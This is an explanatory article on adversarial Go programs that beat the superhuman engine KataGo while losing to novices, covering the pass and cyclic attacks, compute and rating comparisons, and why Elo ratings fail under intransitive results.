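# Narrow specialists and generally weaker attackers: how a lesser AI system beats a stronger one

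## The Go programs that beat a champion engine and lose to beginners

Some AI systems reliably lose to opponents that are worse than they are at the same task. The best-documented case comes from Go, a board game in which machines have outplayed top professionals since 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, is stronger than AlphaGo was. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs to play against KataGo. Although these programs are bad at Go, they won more than 97% of their games at settings where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

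The attacker, meaning the player that learns to defeat one particular engine, beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human who plays ordinary Go against it, yet a human novice beats the attacker. According to *Human games*, the project's record of these matches, the novice, Tony Wang, who is also the paper's first author, beat the strongest attacker twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat a second, cruder one by more than 250 points both times. Four games by one person would be weak evidence on their own, but the group also put the strongest attacker on a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at a novice's rank. Against Wang, the attackers chose their moves as if he would reply the way KataGo does, which may have weakened their play. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the human would have changed the results, since the attackers do poorly even against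 other versions of KataGo.

Most games with ranked players are roughly transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is the familiar exception, and people did not expect high-level Go to be another.

### How KataGo learns and searches

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a group with no empty point left next to it comes off the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Players score points for the area of the board they hold, White gets a few extra points for moving second, and the player with more points wins.

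KataGo's judgement sits in a neural network with two main outputs. For any position, the policy output gives each possible move a probability of being a good one, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, compare the network to a player's intuition. The counterpart of a player's calculation ("if I go there, what comes next?") is a search that KataGo runs before each move. It grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step of the search starts at the current board and walks down the tree, choosing at every turn the move c with the highest score:

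V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average estimated value, for the player about to move, of the positions the search has already examined after that move. P(c) is the network's initial probability for the move, N(c) is the number of times the search has gone through it, and N is the total for all the moves at that point. The first term favours moves that have had high estimated values so far, and the second favours rarely searched moves to which the network gave a high probability. When the walk reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, KataGo adds it and evaluates it with the network.

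Go programmers measure this effort in visits, the number of positions an engine examines before a move. With one visit, KataGo does no search and plays straight from its policy output, at about the level of a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that it surpasses the best humans somewhere beyond 128 visits. Their main tests used 4,096 visits, but they also tried ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

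KataGo trains without human games. It starts from random play and learns from games against copies of itself, a method called self-play. Training pushes the policy output towards the moves the search visited most, and the value output towards the actual result of the game. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better moves to copy. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, ran this cycle for 19 days and 4.2 million games. A much longer run on volunteers' machines later produced the network that Wang and colleagues attacked.

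Gleave and colleagues point out that self-play always gives the learner an opponent of exactly its own strength, so the difficulty rises at the right pace. But KataGo trains on the positions that two copies of KataGo reach. If neither copy ever steers towards some kind of position, training does little to correct the network's evaluation of it, however wrong that evaluation is.

Players and engines alike get their rankings from Elo ratings. Each player has a single number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. If the ratings are A and B, the chance that the first player wins is

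1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Only the difference between two players' Elo ratings matters, as *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) notes, so adding 1,000 points to everybody would change no prediction. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, in the statistics magazine Chance, gives the standard example, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A player rated 2,400 should therefore beat one rated 2,000 in 10 games out of 11, or about 91% of the time. Against a third player rated 1,600, the odds become a hundred to one. No three ratings can make the first player the favourite against the second, the second against the third, and the third against the first, which is the pattern the Go attackers produced.

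### Training against a frozen victim

On the board, Wang and colleagues' attackers could only place stones or pass, like any other player. They also had a copy of the victim (the engine under attack). An attacker could give KataGo's network any position as input and read the output, but could not see the numbers inside the network. The victim was frozen throughout, so KataGo did not learn from its defeats. This fairly reflects how people use such engines, as a download that stays the same until the next release.

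The attacker trains by KataGo's own procedure, except that it plays all its games against the victim, KataGo, instead of against itself. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. The attacker learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo's strong play.

The attacker's search also had to change. An ordinary engine uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense only when the opponent is a copy of itself. The attacker instead uses its own network on its own turns and draws a move from KataGo's policy output on KataGo's turns. Wang and colleagues used this method for training. It takes relatively little computation, but it treats KataGo as if it never searched, and so underestimates a victim that does. They also built an exact version that runs KataGo's entire search at each of KataGo's turns in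 the tree. This multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, which makes it impractical against a victim that looks at thousands of positions.

The attacker's network starts from random numbers. Starting from a copy of KataGo's network would have required access that the attacker was not supposed to have. Wang and colleagues also wanted the attacker to look for weaknesses, and a copy might just have become a slightly stronger KataGo. But a random network loses practically every game against a strong engine, so it has little to learn from the results. KataGo's training code partly solves this problem because it also trains the network to predict who will end up owning each point on the board, and even a lost game provides a lot of that information.

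The rest of the remedy was a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish saved networks from throughout its training, so the attacker could begin against a weak early version and move to a later one once it was winning more than half its games. The attacker that eventually did best faced eleven saved networks playing without search, then the last of them with search increasing from 2 visits to 131,072. For nearly all of this second stage, it had to win three-quarters of its games before moving up. Gleave and colleagues report that it took about 200 million training steps to win over 95% of games against KataGo without search, and another 300 million to reliably beat KataGo at 4,096 visits. After that, it needed only small amounts of extra training to beat harder opponents.

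Wang and colleagues also defined success narrowly, because anybody can beat KataGo by training a better version or letting the same one think for longer. They tracked how much computing power the attacker used, which stayed well below the victim's, and looked for an attacker that beats the victim but loses to an opponent the victim beats. A program that had only found a more efficient way to become good at Go would have failed the second test, and they say they would have hesitated to call it an attack.

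### The pass attacker

The first attacker this process produced wins by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It claims one corner of the board and leaves nearly everything else to KataGo. Then it places some stones in KataGo's area that KataGo could easily capture, and passes. KataGo, apparently far ahead, also passes, which ends the game with a win for the attacker.

The attacker wins because of the scoring rules. When two people finish a game, they agree on which stones are effectively captured and remove them. An engine needs a fixed procedure, and the matches used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are standard in computer Go. The program first removes stones that are provably dead, meaning that no sequence of moves could save them. Every remaining stone then scores a point for its colour, and an empty region scores for a colour only if no stone of the other colour borders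 it. The attacker's scattered stones would be captured in practice, but they could survive if KataGo failed to defend, so they stay on the board. KataGo's large empty region therefore borders stones of both colours and scores for neither side, while the attacker's small corner counts in full.

Against KataGo without search, this attacker wins 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues examined 250 of the games and found that KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move on the board, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its winning margin at about 135 points, when it was one pass away from losing by an average of 86. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the attacker's games are so unlike self-play games that KataGo's value output has no basis for evaluating them.

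In a LessWrong discussion of the paper's first version, *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several Go players argued that KataGo had won these games by any standard a human would apply, and that the attack exploited a scoring technicality. Some also claimed that KataGo had been trained under different rules from the ones used to judge it. That was wrong, and at least two of them withdrew the claim in the same thread. KataGo's training covers many rule sets, the network receives the current rules as input, and the rules of these matches, under which its passes were blunders, were at least as common in training as any other. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass as a courtesy when it plays humans.

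Another complaint from the thread, that hardly anyone runs KataGo without search, has held up better. A little search fixes the problem, because KataGo then examines what happens if both sides pass. Even when the attacker used the exact, compute-heavy model of its victim, it won 88% of games against KataGo at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. The pass attack thus exposes a real error in the network, but it is little evidence about superhuman opponents, because KataGo is not superhuman at one visit or even at eight.

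### The cyclic attacker

To rule out the passing trick, Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could pass only when every other legal move lay inside territory that was already secure. The patch barely changed KataGo's strength, and the pass attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version. They then repeated the training procedure against the patched engine, and the new attacker learned a different exploit.

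The attacker lets KataGo build a large chain of stones that forms a closed loop, then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures it whole. KataGo seems to treat such loops as almost impossible to kill. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur (6 dan) on the team, analysed a typical game on the project's *Game analysis* page. KataGo plays Black and searches 1,600 positions a move. The attacker opens poorly, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine agrees. At move 20 the attacker starts building a small square group of stones in one quarter of the board that would normally be considered dead. Elsewhere it stays near the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo. At move 74 it begins using the dead group as the inside of a trap. KataGo's stones form a loop around the group, and over the next hundred-odd moves the attacker surrounds that loop with its own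 stones.

Until move 189, KataGo can still save the group with a simple move that Pelrine thinks someone who has played Go for a few months might find. The game goes on for another 109 moves after that, and KataGo loses by 83.5 points.

KataGo's own estimates show how poorly it evaluates the position. In another game, at 4,096 visits, it estimates its chance of winning at 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250 and above 99% on move 254. The estimate drops below 1% again at move 266, returns to 99% at move 268 and is below 1% at move 272, one move before the attacker captures the group. David Wu suggests that engines of this type have trouble judging the status of groups that form a loop, and that such groups are normally very rare.

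| Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 99.9% |
| Cyclic | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Cyclic | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Cyclic | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

These figures are all against KataGo without the patch. The cyclic attacker had trained against the patched version, so its wins here show that it was not just exploiting some oddity of the patch. It did slightly worse against the patched engine at 4,096 visits (95.7%). The attacker examined only 600 positions a move in all the cyclic matches. The last two rows are based on 50 games each, so the 72% could easily be off by a dozen points in either direction. KataGo also had to spread the ten million visits over 1,024 parallel threads to finish in reasonable time, which makes it somewhat weaker for a given number of visits.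 More search does help KataGo, but it still lost most of its games at ten million visits, which is more than almost anyone could use in practice.

The attacker captures a large group in the ordinary way and would be ahead under any rules that people play by, so the scoring objection does not apply here. One commenter in the LessWrong thread made this point as soon as the new games appeared, and people have since learned the technique and won with it themselves. Later versions of KataGo have trained on looped positions, and newer defences stop this particular attacker, but *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's home page, reports that new attackers still beat the defended engines.

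When the trap fails, the attacker has no other way to win, because it has given away most of the board to set it. The project's page *Cyclic attack* lists defeats by 127.5, 155.5, 231.5 and 282.5 points. Pelrine also examined ten of the attacker's losses. In four of them, it could have captured the loop at once or on its next turn but let KataGo escape. Sometimes this was because it wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend, and perhaps sometimes because it is not very good at Go.

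### Narrow specialist or generally weaker attacker

Both attackers are clearly poor players. There are two possible explanations for why they still beat KataGo.

The attacker may be a narrow specialist, fitted to one victim or one kind of flaw and poor at the task in general. Wang and colleagues interpret their results this way. On this account, the attacker wins because it learned where KataGo goes wrong from about a million training games against it, and it plays badly against others because nothing in its training rewarded playing well against them.

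The adversary may instead be winning as a generally weaker attacker, one with less overall ability than the victim and no special fitting to it. This is plausible because KataGo trained by playing itself and so seldom saw the kinds of positions a clumsy opponent produces. Wang and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar positions cause the premature passes. If unfamiliarity were enough, almost any sufficiently strange player might win by accident, and the adversary's long training against KataGo would have done little more than make its play strange.

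An attacker that beats KataGo but loses to a novice could be a narrow specialist, or it could be winning because it is generally weak. Changing the opponent or the attacker's training would help distinguish these explanations. If the attacker is a specialist, it should lose most of its advantage against a different engine, or even a different version of the same one, and a weak player without its training should have almost no success against KataGo. If general weakness explains the wins, the choice of victim should matter much less, and unusual players without that training should win a fair share of their games.

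The patch against passing created a new flaw. In some positions, which Go players call seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass, and the patched KataGo usually could not. One further attacker learned to set up one seki after another. It consistently beat the patched KataGo, but it was so narrow a specialist that it lost to the unpatched version, which runs on the identical network.

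## Weaker in what: compute, network size, search, rating and general competence

An attacker can be weaker than its victim in training compute, network size, amount of search, rating, or overall competence at the task. The cyclic attacker is weaker than KataGo in all five. Other attackers are weaker by some measures and stronger by others. The pass attacker searches far more than the victim it beats, and one later attacker had more than four times its victim's training compute but was probably still a poor Go player.

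### Training compute

Wang and colleagues measure training compute in days of work by one V100, an Nvidia graphics processor. They used several newer processors and converted the time by measuring how fast each generated games. Training took 20.4 V100-days for the pass attacker and 2,223 for the cyclic attacker.

KataGo's training compute is harder to establish, because volunteers did much of the training on their own machines. The developer's records of an earlier, private run total 6,730 V100-days. The network under attack had trained on about 2.4 times as much data as that run produced, so Wang and colleagues scaled the figure up to 15,881 V100-days. They treat this as a minimum, since the volunteers' run used larger networks and more search, which take more compute per piece of data. By this estimate, the pass attacker used 0.13% of its victim's compute and the cyclic attacker 14%. A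 2024 follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues), allowed for the extra search and raised the estimate to 21,681 V100-days, which lowers the cyclic attacker's share to about 10%.

The cyclic attacker was already winning most of its games with much less compute. After 750 days of training (4.7% of KataGo's compute, on the original estimate), it won 65% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. After 1,206 days (7.6%), it won 94%. The last thousand days, which included training against the curriculum's victims that used the most search, raised its win rate only to 95.7%.

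The gap looks much wider when measured in training games. KataGo trained on 56.6 million, the cyclic attacker on about a million and the pass attacker on 92,000, so even the cyclic attacker used less than 2% as many as KataGo. Its games took a lot of compute because KataGo was playing in them, and the compute per game rises in proportion to the victim's search, which was enormous late in the curriculum. Much of the 14% therefore went to running KataGo, which makes it a poor measure of how much the attacker had to learn.

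The percentage also depends on which computation is counted. None of these figures include the computation that produced KataGo, although the attacker could not have trained without it. Tseng and colleagues do include the compute used for any earlier attacker that a new one grew out of. One of their attackers, which wins 75% of its games against a May 2024 KataGo at 4,096 visits, took 9% of the victim's compute to build from scratch. Somebody who already had the older attacker it started from would need only the additional training, which took 293 days, or 0.7%.

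An attacker can also have more training compute than its victim and still be the worse player. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go engine on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, for just 563 V100-days. They estimate that it reaches the level of the top humans at 32,768 visits. They then trained the old cyclic attacker against it for another 409 days, after which the attacker won 78% of its games against the new engine at 65,536 visits. Including its earlier training, the attacker had used 467% of its victim's training compute to learn to capture loops.

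### Network size

KataGo's networks process the board through a sequence of blocks, which are small stacks of layers. Each layer computes a set of values, called channels, for every point on the board. The victim has 40 blocks and 256 channels, while both attackers have 6 blocks and 96 channels. The victim has 46.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each attacker has 1.0 million. Evaluating a position once takes about 0.7 billion arithmetic operations for an attacker's network and 33.4 billion for the victim's, roughly 48 times as many. KataGo's own early networks were as small as the attackers', and three of them were the cyclic attacker's first opponents.

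A network forty-eight times smaller than another of the same design has a real handicap, but size is a poor guide to strength when the designs differ. Tseng and colleagues trained an 8-block transformer and a 10-block network of KataGo's type. The transformer had five times as many parameters, but the KataGo-type network learned faster and ended up slightly stronger. KataGo's newer 18-block networks beat its 40-block ones when both get the same computation per move, despite having little more than half the parameters.

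A small network may also be enough for an attack, because it has to evaluate a much smaller set of positions than KataGo's network, which has to evaluate every kind that strong players reach. Most of the positions in the attacker's set lead towards a loop. The attacker also uses more than its small network when it searches.

### Search

The cyclic attacker uses 600 visits a move and KataGo uses 4,096 or ten million, but these counts are not directly comparable. According to Tseng and colleagues, about half of the attacker's visits run KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. That network takes forty-eight times as much computation to run as the attacker's, so it accounts for some 98% of the computation behind each of the attacker's moves. The 600 visits take about as much computation as 306 of KataGo's, or about a thirteenth of what KataGo uses at 4,096 visits.

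The attacker thus borrows some strength, but only to predict KataGo's replies. The small network still proposes the attacker's own moves and estimates who is winning.

Tseng and colleagues tested how much search matters by removing it, so that each attacker chose moves directly from its own small network without using the victim's. Three of their later attackers still won 13% to 29% of their games against defended versions of KataGo at 512 visits. When the attackers searched with 64 visits, they won 55% to 91%. Wang and colleagues found that the original cyclic attacker did best with 128 to 600 visits. More visits didn't help and may have made it slightly worse.

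The pass attacker is weaker than KataGo in compute, network size and rating, but it searched more. It used 600 visits against a KataGo that did not search at all, and nobody has shown that it wins with equal or less search.

Visit counts also don't show whether a search looks at the right moves. Against ordinary opponents, KataGo's rating rises steadily with the logarithm of its visits. Wang and colleagues put the gain from 1,600 to 80,000 visits at 834 Elo points for one of its networks, or nearly 150 points per doubling. If that rate held, going from 4,096 visits to a million would add almost 1,200 points. Against the cyclic attacker, the same increase cut KataGo's losses from 97% to 82% of games, equivalent to a gain of about 360 Elo points. The sampling error on the 82% is too small to explain the difference.

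The attacker seems to have learned to hide its trap from deeper searches. Pelrine analyzed 25 wins by an older version of the attacker over KataGo with modest search, and 25 by the final version over KataGo at ten million visits. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in the older games and 8.4 in the newer ones, so it had to look further ahead to see the danger. The team also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions where it had made its decisive mistake at a million visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

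Tseng and colleagues define training-compute robustness, which covers both training and search. For a given engine and failure rate p, it is the least compute needed to train an attacker that beats the engine at least 1 − p of the time while using no more computation per move than the engine. Researchers can only find upper limits to this number, because someone may always discover a method that needs less compute. The cyclic attacker shows that training an attacker to beat KataGo at 4,096 visits 97% of the time takes at most 2,223 V100-days. The pass attacker's wins over KataGo without search wouldn't count, because that attacker uses more computation per move than KataGo does.

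### Rating

KGS, the public server where the cyclic attacker earned its novice's rank, put it at around 17 kyu. Kyu are the lower ranks in Go, and their numbers fall as players improve. After 1 kyu comes 1 dan, and dan numbers rise. KGS's *Anchors*, a help page on the ranking system, gives the range as roughly 30 kyu to 9 dan, so the attacker stands about 13 ranks above the bottom and 25 below the top. GNU Go, an old program much weaker than any modern engine, holds a rank of 10 or 11 kyu there. The server turns a difference in rank into a probability of winning, which KGS's *Rating System Math* gives as

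1 / (1 + e^(k × (rank of B − rank of A)))

for player A against player B, where k is a constant. This is the same curve as the Elo formula, with ranks in place of points.

KataGo's rating takes more work, because the version under attack had not played a match against top professionals. Wang and colleagues reached it through a chain of other matches:

1. ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. Wang and colleagues assume that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which puts it about 400 points above that player's 3,845 on the rating site goratings.org, at 4,245.
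2. ELF OpenGo's final version is about 150 points stronger, at 4,395, and the best KataGo network of 2019 is at least as good.
3. The KataGo under attack, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against that 2019 network at 1,600 visits. This puts it 823 points lower. The 2019 network would gain another 834 by searching 80,000 positions, as ELF OpenGo did against the professionals.
4. Subtracting both numbers from 4,395 leaves 2,738 for KataGo without search. With 512 visits it gains 1,762 points and reaches 4,500, more than 600 above the best human.

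The weakest step is probably the assumption about ELF OpenGo, since 20 straight wins are statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%. Errors also grow when a chain spans a large gap in strength. The same researchers rated a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught Go and chess program, at 3,174, 3,419 or 3,813, depending on which weaker program they measured it against. The estimate for KataGo has better support, because games on KGS independently place its searchless version among strong European players. Tseng and colleagues' figures imply a rating of about 5,120 for KataGo at 4,096 visits.

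The attacker's 17 kyu rank is limited as evidence of its strength in the same way as its games against Wang, because its search again treated human opponents as if they were KataGo. Users of a public server can also play the same bot repeatedly and learn its habits, which tends to lower its rank.

Even an exact rank would measure only how well the attacker does against the people who played it. A rating based only on its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits would put it about 620 points above KataGo.

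### General competence

No unit measures overall competence at Go. The closest measure is a rank earned against many different people. An expert's reading of the games can support it, as Pelrine's did when he found the attacker playing badly from the first moves. Another sign is how well a player copes when conditions change. Like KataGo, the attackers trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19. Against KataGo at 8,192 visits, the cyclic attacker builds its loop and wins only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger. It loses on smaller boards, where it has to play ordinary Go.

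Researchers usually measure a language model's general ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. A good benchmark can track playing strength closely. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes one for language models that play Go, and reports a correlation of 0.92 between the models' scores and their Elo ratings from games against one another. The cyclic attacker would presumably do poorly on a test of good Go moves. The low score would accurately reflect how it plays in general, but wouldn't show that it beats KataGo.

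Measures of general strength also don't predict which victims are easy to exploit. In experiments with the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents that were closely matched in direct play. Their results differed by 28 points against a program trained specifically to beat them, although this rests on a single training run for each.

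### Why the attacker must lose to someone the victim beats

Defining an attack as any win by a player with much less training compute would be too broad, because it would include KataGo's 2019 wins over ELF OpenGo. KataGo had trained for only 513 V100-days, but its training methods were far more efficient than ELF OpenGo's and had made it a slightly better Go player. Its wins revealed no particular flaw in ELF OpenGo.

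In a more extreme case, anyone who has the file containing an engine's network can run a copy against the original and win half the games without any training. Tseng and colleagues point out that every engine's training-compute robustness at the 50% level is therefore zero against such an attacker. Requiring attackers to use little compute would also have excluded the attack on the transformer engine, which worked in the same way as the attack on KataGo but used more training compute.

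A human expert fits the measures badly for other reasons. Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from the attacking program's games and used it to beat KataGo at 100,000 visits. Training compute in V100-days and network size in blocks don't apply to a person. He is a 6-dan amateur, far below KataGo by rating but far above the program he learned from. He is too good at Go in general to be a narrow specialist, but he also isn't just a generally weaker attacker, because he came with a method made for a specific flaw in KataGo.

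A program that places stones at random is at the other extreme. It has no training, network or search, and any beginner beats it. Yet a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost all its test games to such a program.

| Winner and loser | Winner's training compute | Winner's network | Visits per move | Winner's ordinary strength | Loop of wins? |
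|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass attacker beats KataGo without search | 0.13% of loser's | 1/48 of the cost to run | 600 against 1 | Loses to a novice | Yes |
| Cyclic attacker beats KataGo | 10–14% | 1/48 of the cost to run | 600 against 4,096 or more | About 17 kyu | Yes |
| Retrained cyclic attacker beats transformer engine | 467% | 1/29 of the parameters | 600 against 65,536 | Unrated | Likely, but untested |
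| KataGo of 2019 beats ELF OpenGo | Far less | Not compared | 1,600 each | Slightly above loser | No |
| Copy of an engine wins half its games against the original | None | Identical | Equal | Identical | No |
| Human expert beats KataGo | No comparable figure | None | No comparable figure | 6-dan amateur | Yes |
| Random player beats an early KataGo without search | None | None | None | Below any beginner | Yes |

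The last column shows whether the victim beats some third player who in turn beats the attacker, which is the test Wang and colleagues rely on. It uses only the results of games, so it needs no common unit for comparing people, small networks and large ones. If the attacker were simply better at Go than the victim, a player who loses to the victim should lose to the attacker too. That rules out both the KataGo of 2019 and the copy. A victim that was simply bad at Go wouldn't beat the third player.

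The choice of third player affects how surprising the loop is. For the Go attackers, a novice is enough. For Pelrine, it would take a stronger player, such as a top professional, who loses to KataGo but would be expected to beat Pelrine. The cyclic attacker's loop therefore involves a much larger gap in skill between KataGo and the third player. Compute still matters, because an attack that needed a hundred times the compute used to train KataGo would be much less of a practical worry, even though the loop would be just as real.

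The random player never trained against KataGo or anything else, yet it also passes the test, assuming the early network can beat an ordinary beginner. A loop of wins is good evidence that the attacker wins because of a flaw in the victim rather than superior skill. It doesn't show whether the attacker had to be fitted to that flaw or whether a generally weak player would have found it by chance.

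## Why a single rating cannot predict these games

Elo ratings miss loops of wins because of how they come about. After each game, the rating system compares a player's result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) with the win probability it had predicted, and changes the player's rating by

K × (result − predicted probability)

where K is a constant, typically 16 or 32. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. As *Re-evaluating Evaluation* shows, if everyone plays everyone equally often, the ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins matches the actual number. Only the totals count. A player who beats strong opponents and loses to weak ones can end up with the same rating as a player who does the reverse. In rock-paper-scissors, each option wins one pairing and loses the other, so all three get the same rating and Elo predicts a coin toss in games whose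 winner is certain.

The assumption behind Elo is easier to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Even chances give 0, an 88% chance gives 2 and a 98% chance gives 4. A negative number means that the other player is the favourite. Under Elo's formula, the log-odds between two players are the difference between their ratings, with one unit of log-odds equal to about 174 Elo points. Log-odds therefore have to add up along a chain of players, so if A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by exactly 3.

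Elo assumes more than transitivity, so it can go wrong even when there is no loop of players who each beat the next. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives a family of examples. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. A is the favourite against both opponents, but B wins more games in total. Elo therefore ranks B above A and wrongly makes B the favourite when they meet.

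### Splitting a table of results in two

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* shows how to split any table of log-odds into a part that ratings can express and a cyclic part that they can't. Each player's rating is its average log-odds against everyone in the pool, counting 0 for the player against itself. Subtracting the difference in two players' ratings from the log-odds of their pairing leaves the cyclic part, in which every player's advantages over some opponents exactly cancel its disadvantages against others. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a similar split exists for any symmetric two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, even with infinitely many possible players.

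Suppose a Go engine beats an amateur by 4 in log-odds, the amateur beats the attacker by 2, and the attacker beats the engine by 3.5. The last number corresponds to 97% of games, as in the matches against KataGo, and the other two are made up. The ratings are then:

- engine: (0 + 4 − 3.5) / 3 = 0.17
- amateur: (−4 + 0 + 2) / 3 = −0.67
- attacker: (3.5 − 2 + 0) / 3 = 0.50

| Pairing | Actual log-odds | Rating part | Cyclic part |
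|---|---|---|---|
| Engine over amateur | 4.00 | 0.83 | 3.17 |
| Amateur over attacker | 2.00 | −1.17 | 3.17 |
| Attacker over engine | 3.50 | 0.33 | 3.17 |

The attacker gets the highest rating, but the cyclic part is larger than the rating part in every pairing. The ratings predict that the attacker will beat the amateur 76% of the time, but it loses 88% of the time. They predict the right favourite in the other two pairings, but give the engine only a 70% chance against the amateur and the attacker only 58% against the engine. A real Elo system, which matches total wins instead of averaging log-odds, would produce the same order with only about 45 points between top and bottom, so it would predict close to even odds in all three pairings.

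The order of the ratings depends on the made-up numbers. A superhuman engine would beat a real amateur by much more than 4. If the lead were 15, the engine would rank first at 3.83 and the amateur would drop to −4.33, far below the attacker it beats. Either way, the ratings predict the wrong winner in at least one of the three pairings.

Go programs were known to beat each other in loops well before these attacks. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* compares Zen, another Go program, with two versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended version of Elo predicted all three correctly by giving each player two extra numbers to describe the cyclic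 part of the results.

Such a system still has to learn the extra numbers from games between the players in question, so it couldn't have predicted the attack on KataGo. Someone who has only seen rock play paper would conclude that paper is better. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player who seems outclassed may belong to a loop that nobody has seen in full. The same is true of a player who seems to outclass everyone, as KataGo did until the attackers appeared.

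### How the pool changes the rating

The attacker's first place also depends on having so few opponents. Here are the ratings from the same example with more copies of one player in the pool, where copies are evenly matched with one another:

| Pool | Engine | Amateur | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.17 | −0.67 | 0.50 |
| Three amateurs | 1.70 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Fifty amateurs | 3.78 | −0.04 | −1.86 |
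| Three engines | 0.10 | −2.00 | 1.70 |

Adding two amateurs to the pool moves the attacker from first place to last, while adding two engines puts it far ahead, even though nobody plays differently. With fifty amateurs, the ratings predict the amateurs' results almost perfectly. Their only large error is in rating the engine about a 280-to-1 favourite over the attacker, when the engine loses 97% of their games. A large pool of ordinary players makes ratings look very reliable because hardly any of its games are between the engine and the attacker.

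The schedule matters as well as the pool. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that Elo has a single set of final ratings for any fixed schedule that connects all the players. But if the log-odds don't add up along every chain, some schedules lead to different ratings from others. Their proof uses schedules in which only one chain of games connects any two players. Applied to the Go example, such schedules give strange results:

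- If the attacker never plays the amateur, its rating ends up 7.5 above the amateur's, which makes it a favourite by 1,800 to 1 against a player it usually loses to.
- If the attacker never plays the engine, its rating ends up 6 below the engine's, and Elo makes the engine the favourite by 400 to 1.
- If the engine never plays the amateur, the amateur's rating ends up 5.5 above the engine's.

More games on the same schedule wouldn't correct any of this. Many competitions also choose opponents by current rating, so the ratings and the schedule affect each other. Hamilton and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ratings may then never settle.

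### A novice with a professional's rating

The real attacker's results are just as hard to fit into one number. It won 5 of 142 games (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, an engine it had never trained against. Tony Wang calculated what rating a human would have with that win rate against the world's top player, who was rated 3,828 at the time. Losing about 27 games for every win corresponds to an Elo gap of almost 600 points, so the human would be rated about 3,245, high enough for the world's top 250.

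If ELF OpenGo's rating is 4,395, as Wang and colleagues estimate, the attacker's implied rating is about 3,820, practically level with the best human player. The attacker won only five games, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. But even a 1% win rate against the top human would imply a rating above 3,000, and ELF OpenGo is probably stronger than the top human, so the attacker's implied rating should be higher still. Yet this attacker loses to Wang, who describes himself as a weak amateur.

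The attacker ranks below even GNU Go on KGS. Wang and colleagues' figures imply a rating of roughly 1,100 for GNU Go on the professional scale, so the attacker's rating would be lower.

| Opponents | Attacker's result | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo at 4,096 visits | Wins 97.3% | About 5,740 |
| ELF OpenGo | Wins 3.5% | About 3,820 |
| The public on KGS | About 17 kyu | Below 1,100 |

All three ratings come from long chains of matches, and deriving ratings this way assumes transitivity, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But the 640-point spread in their AlphaZero estimates is small compared with the attacker's spread of more than 4,000 points.

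### Do games become more transitive as players improve?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that loops should become rarer among stronger players. The paper represents the possible ways of playing a game as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of looping at that skill level. The shape is wide in the middle, where players of similar skill have different styles that beat one another in loops. It narrows towards the strongest play, where style matters less, and towards the weakest, because few ways of playing lose to everything.

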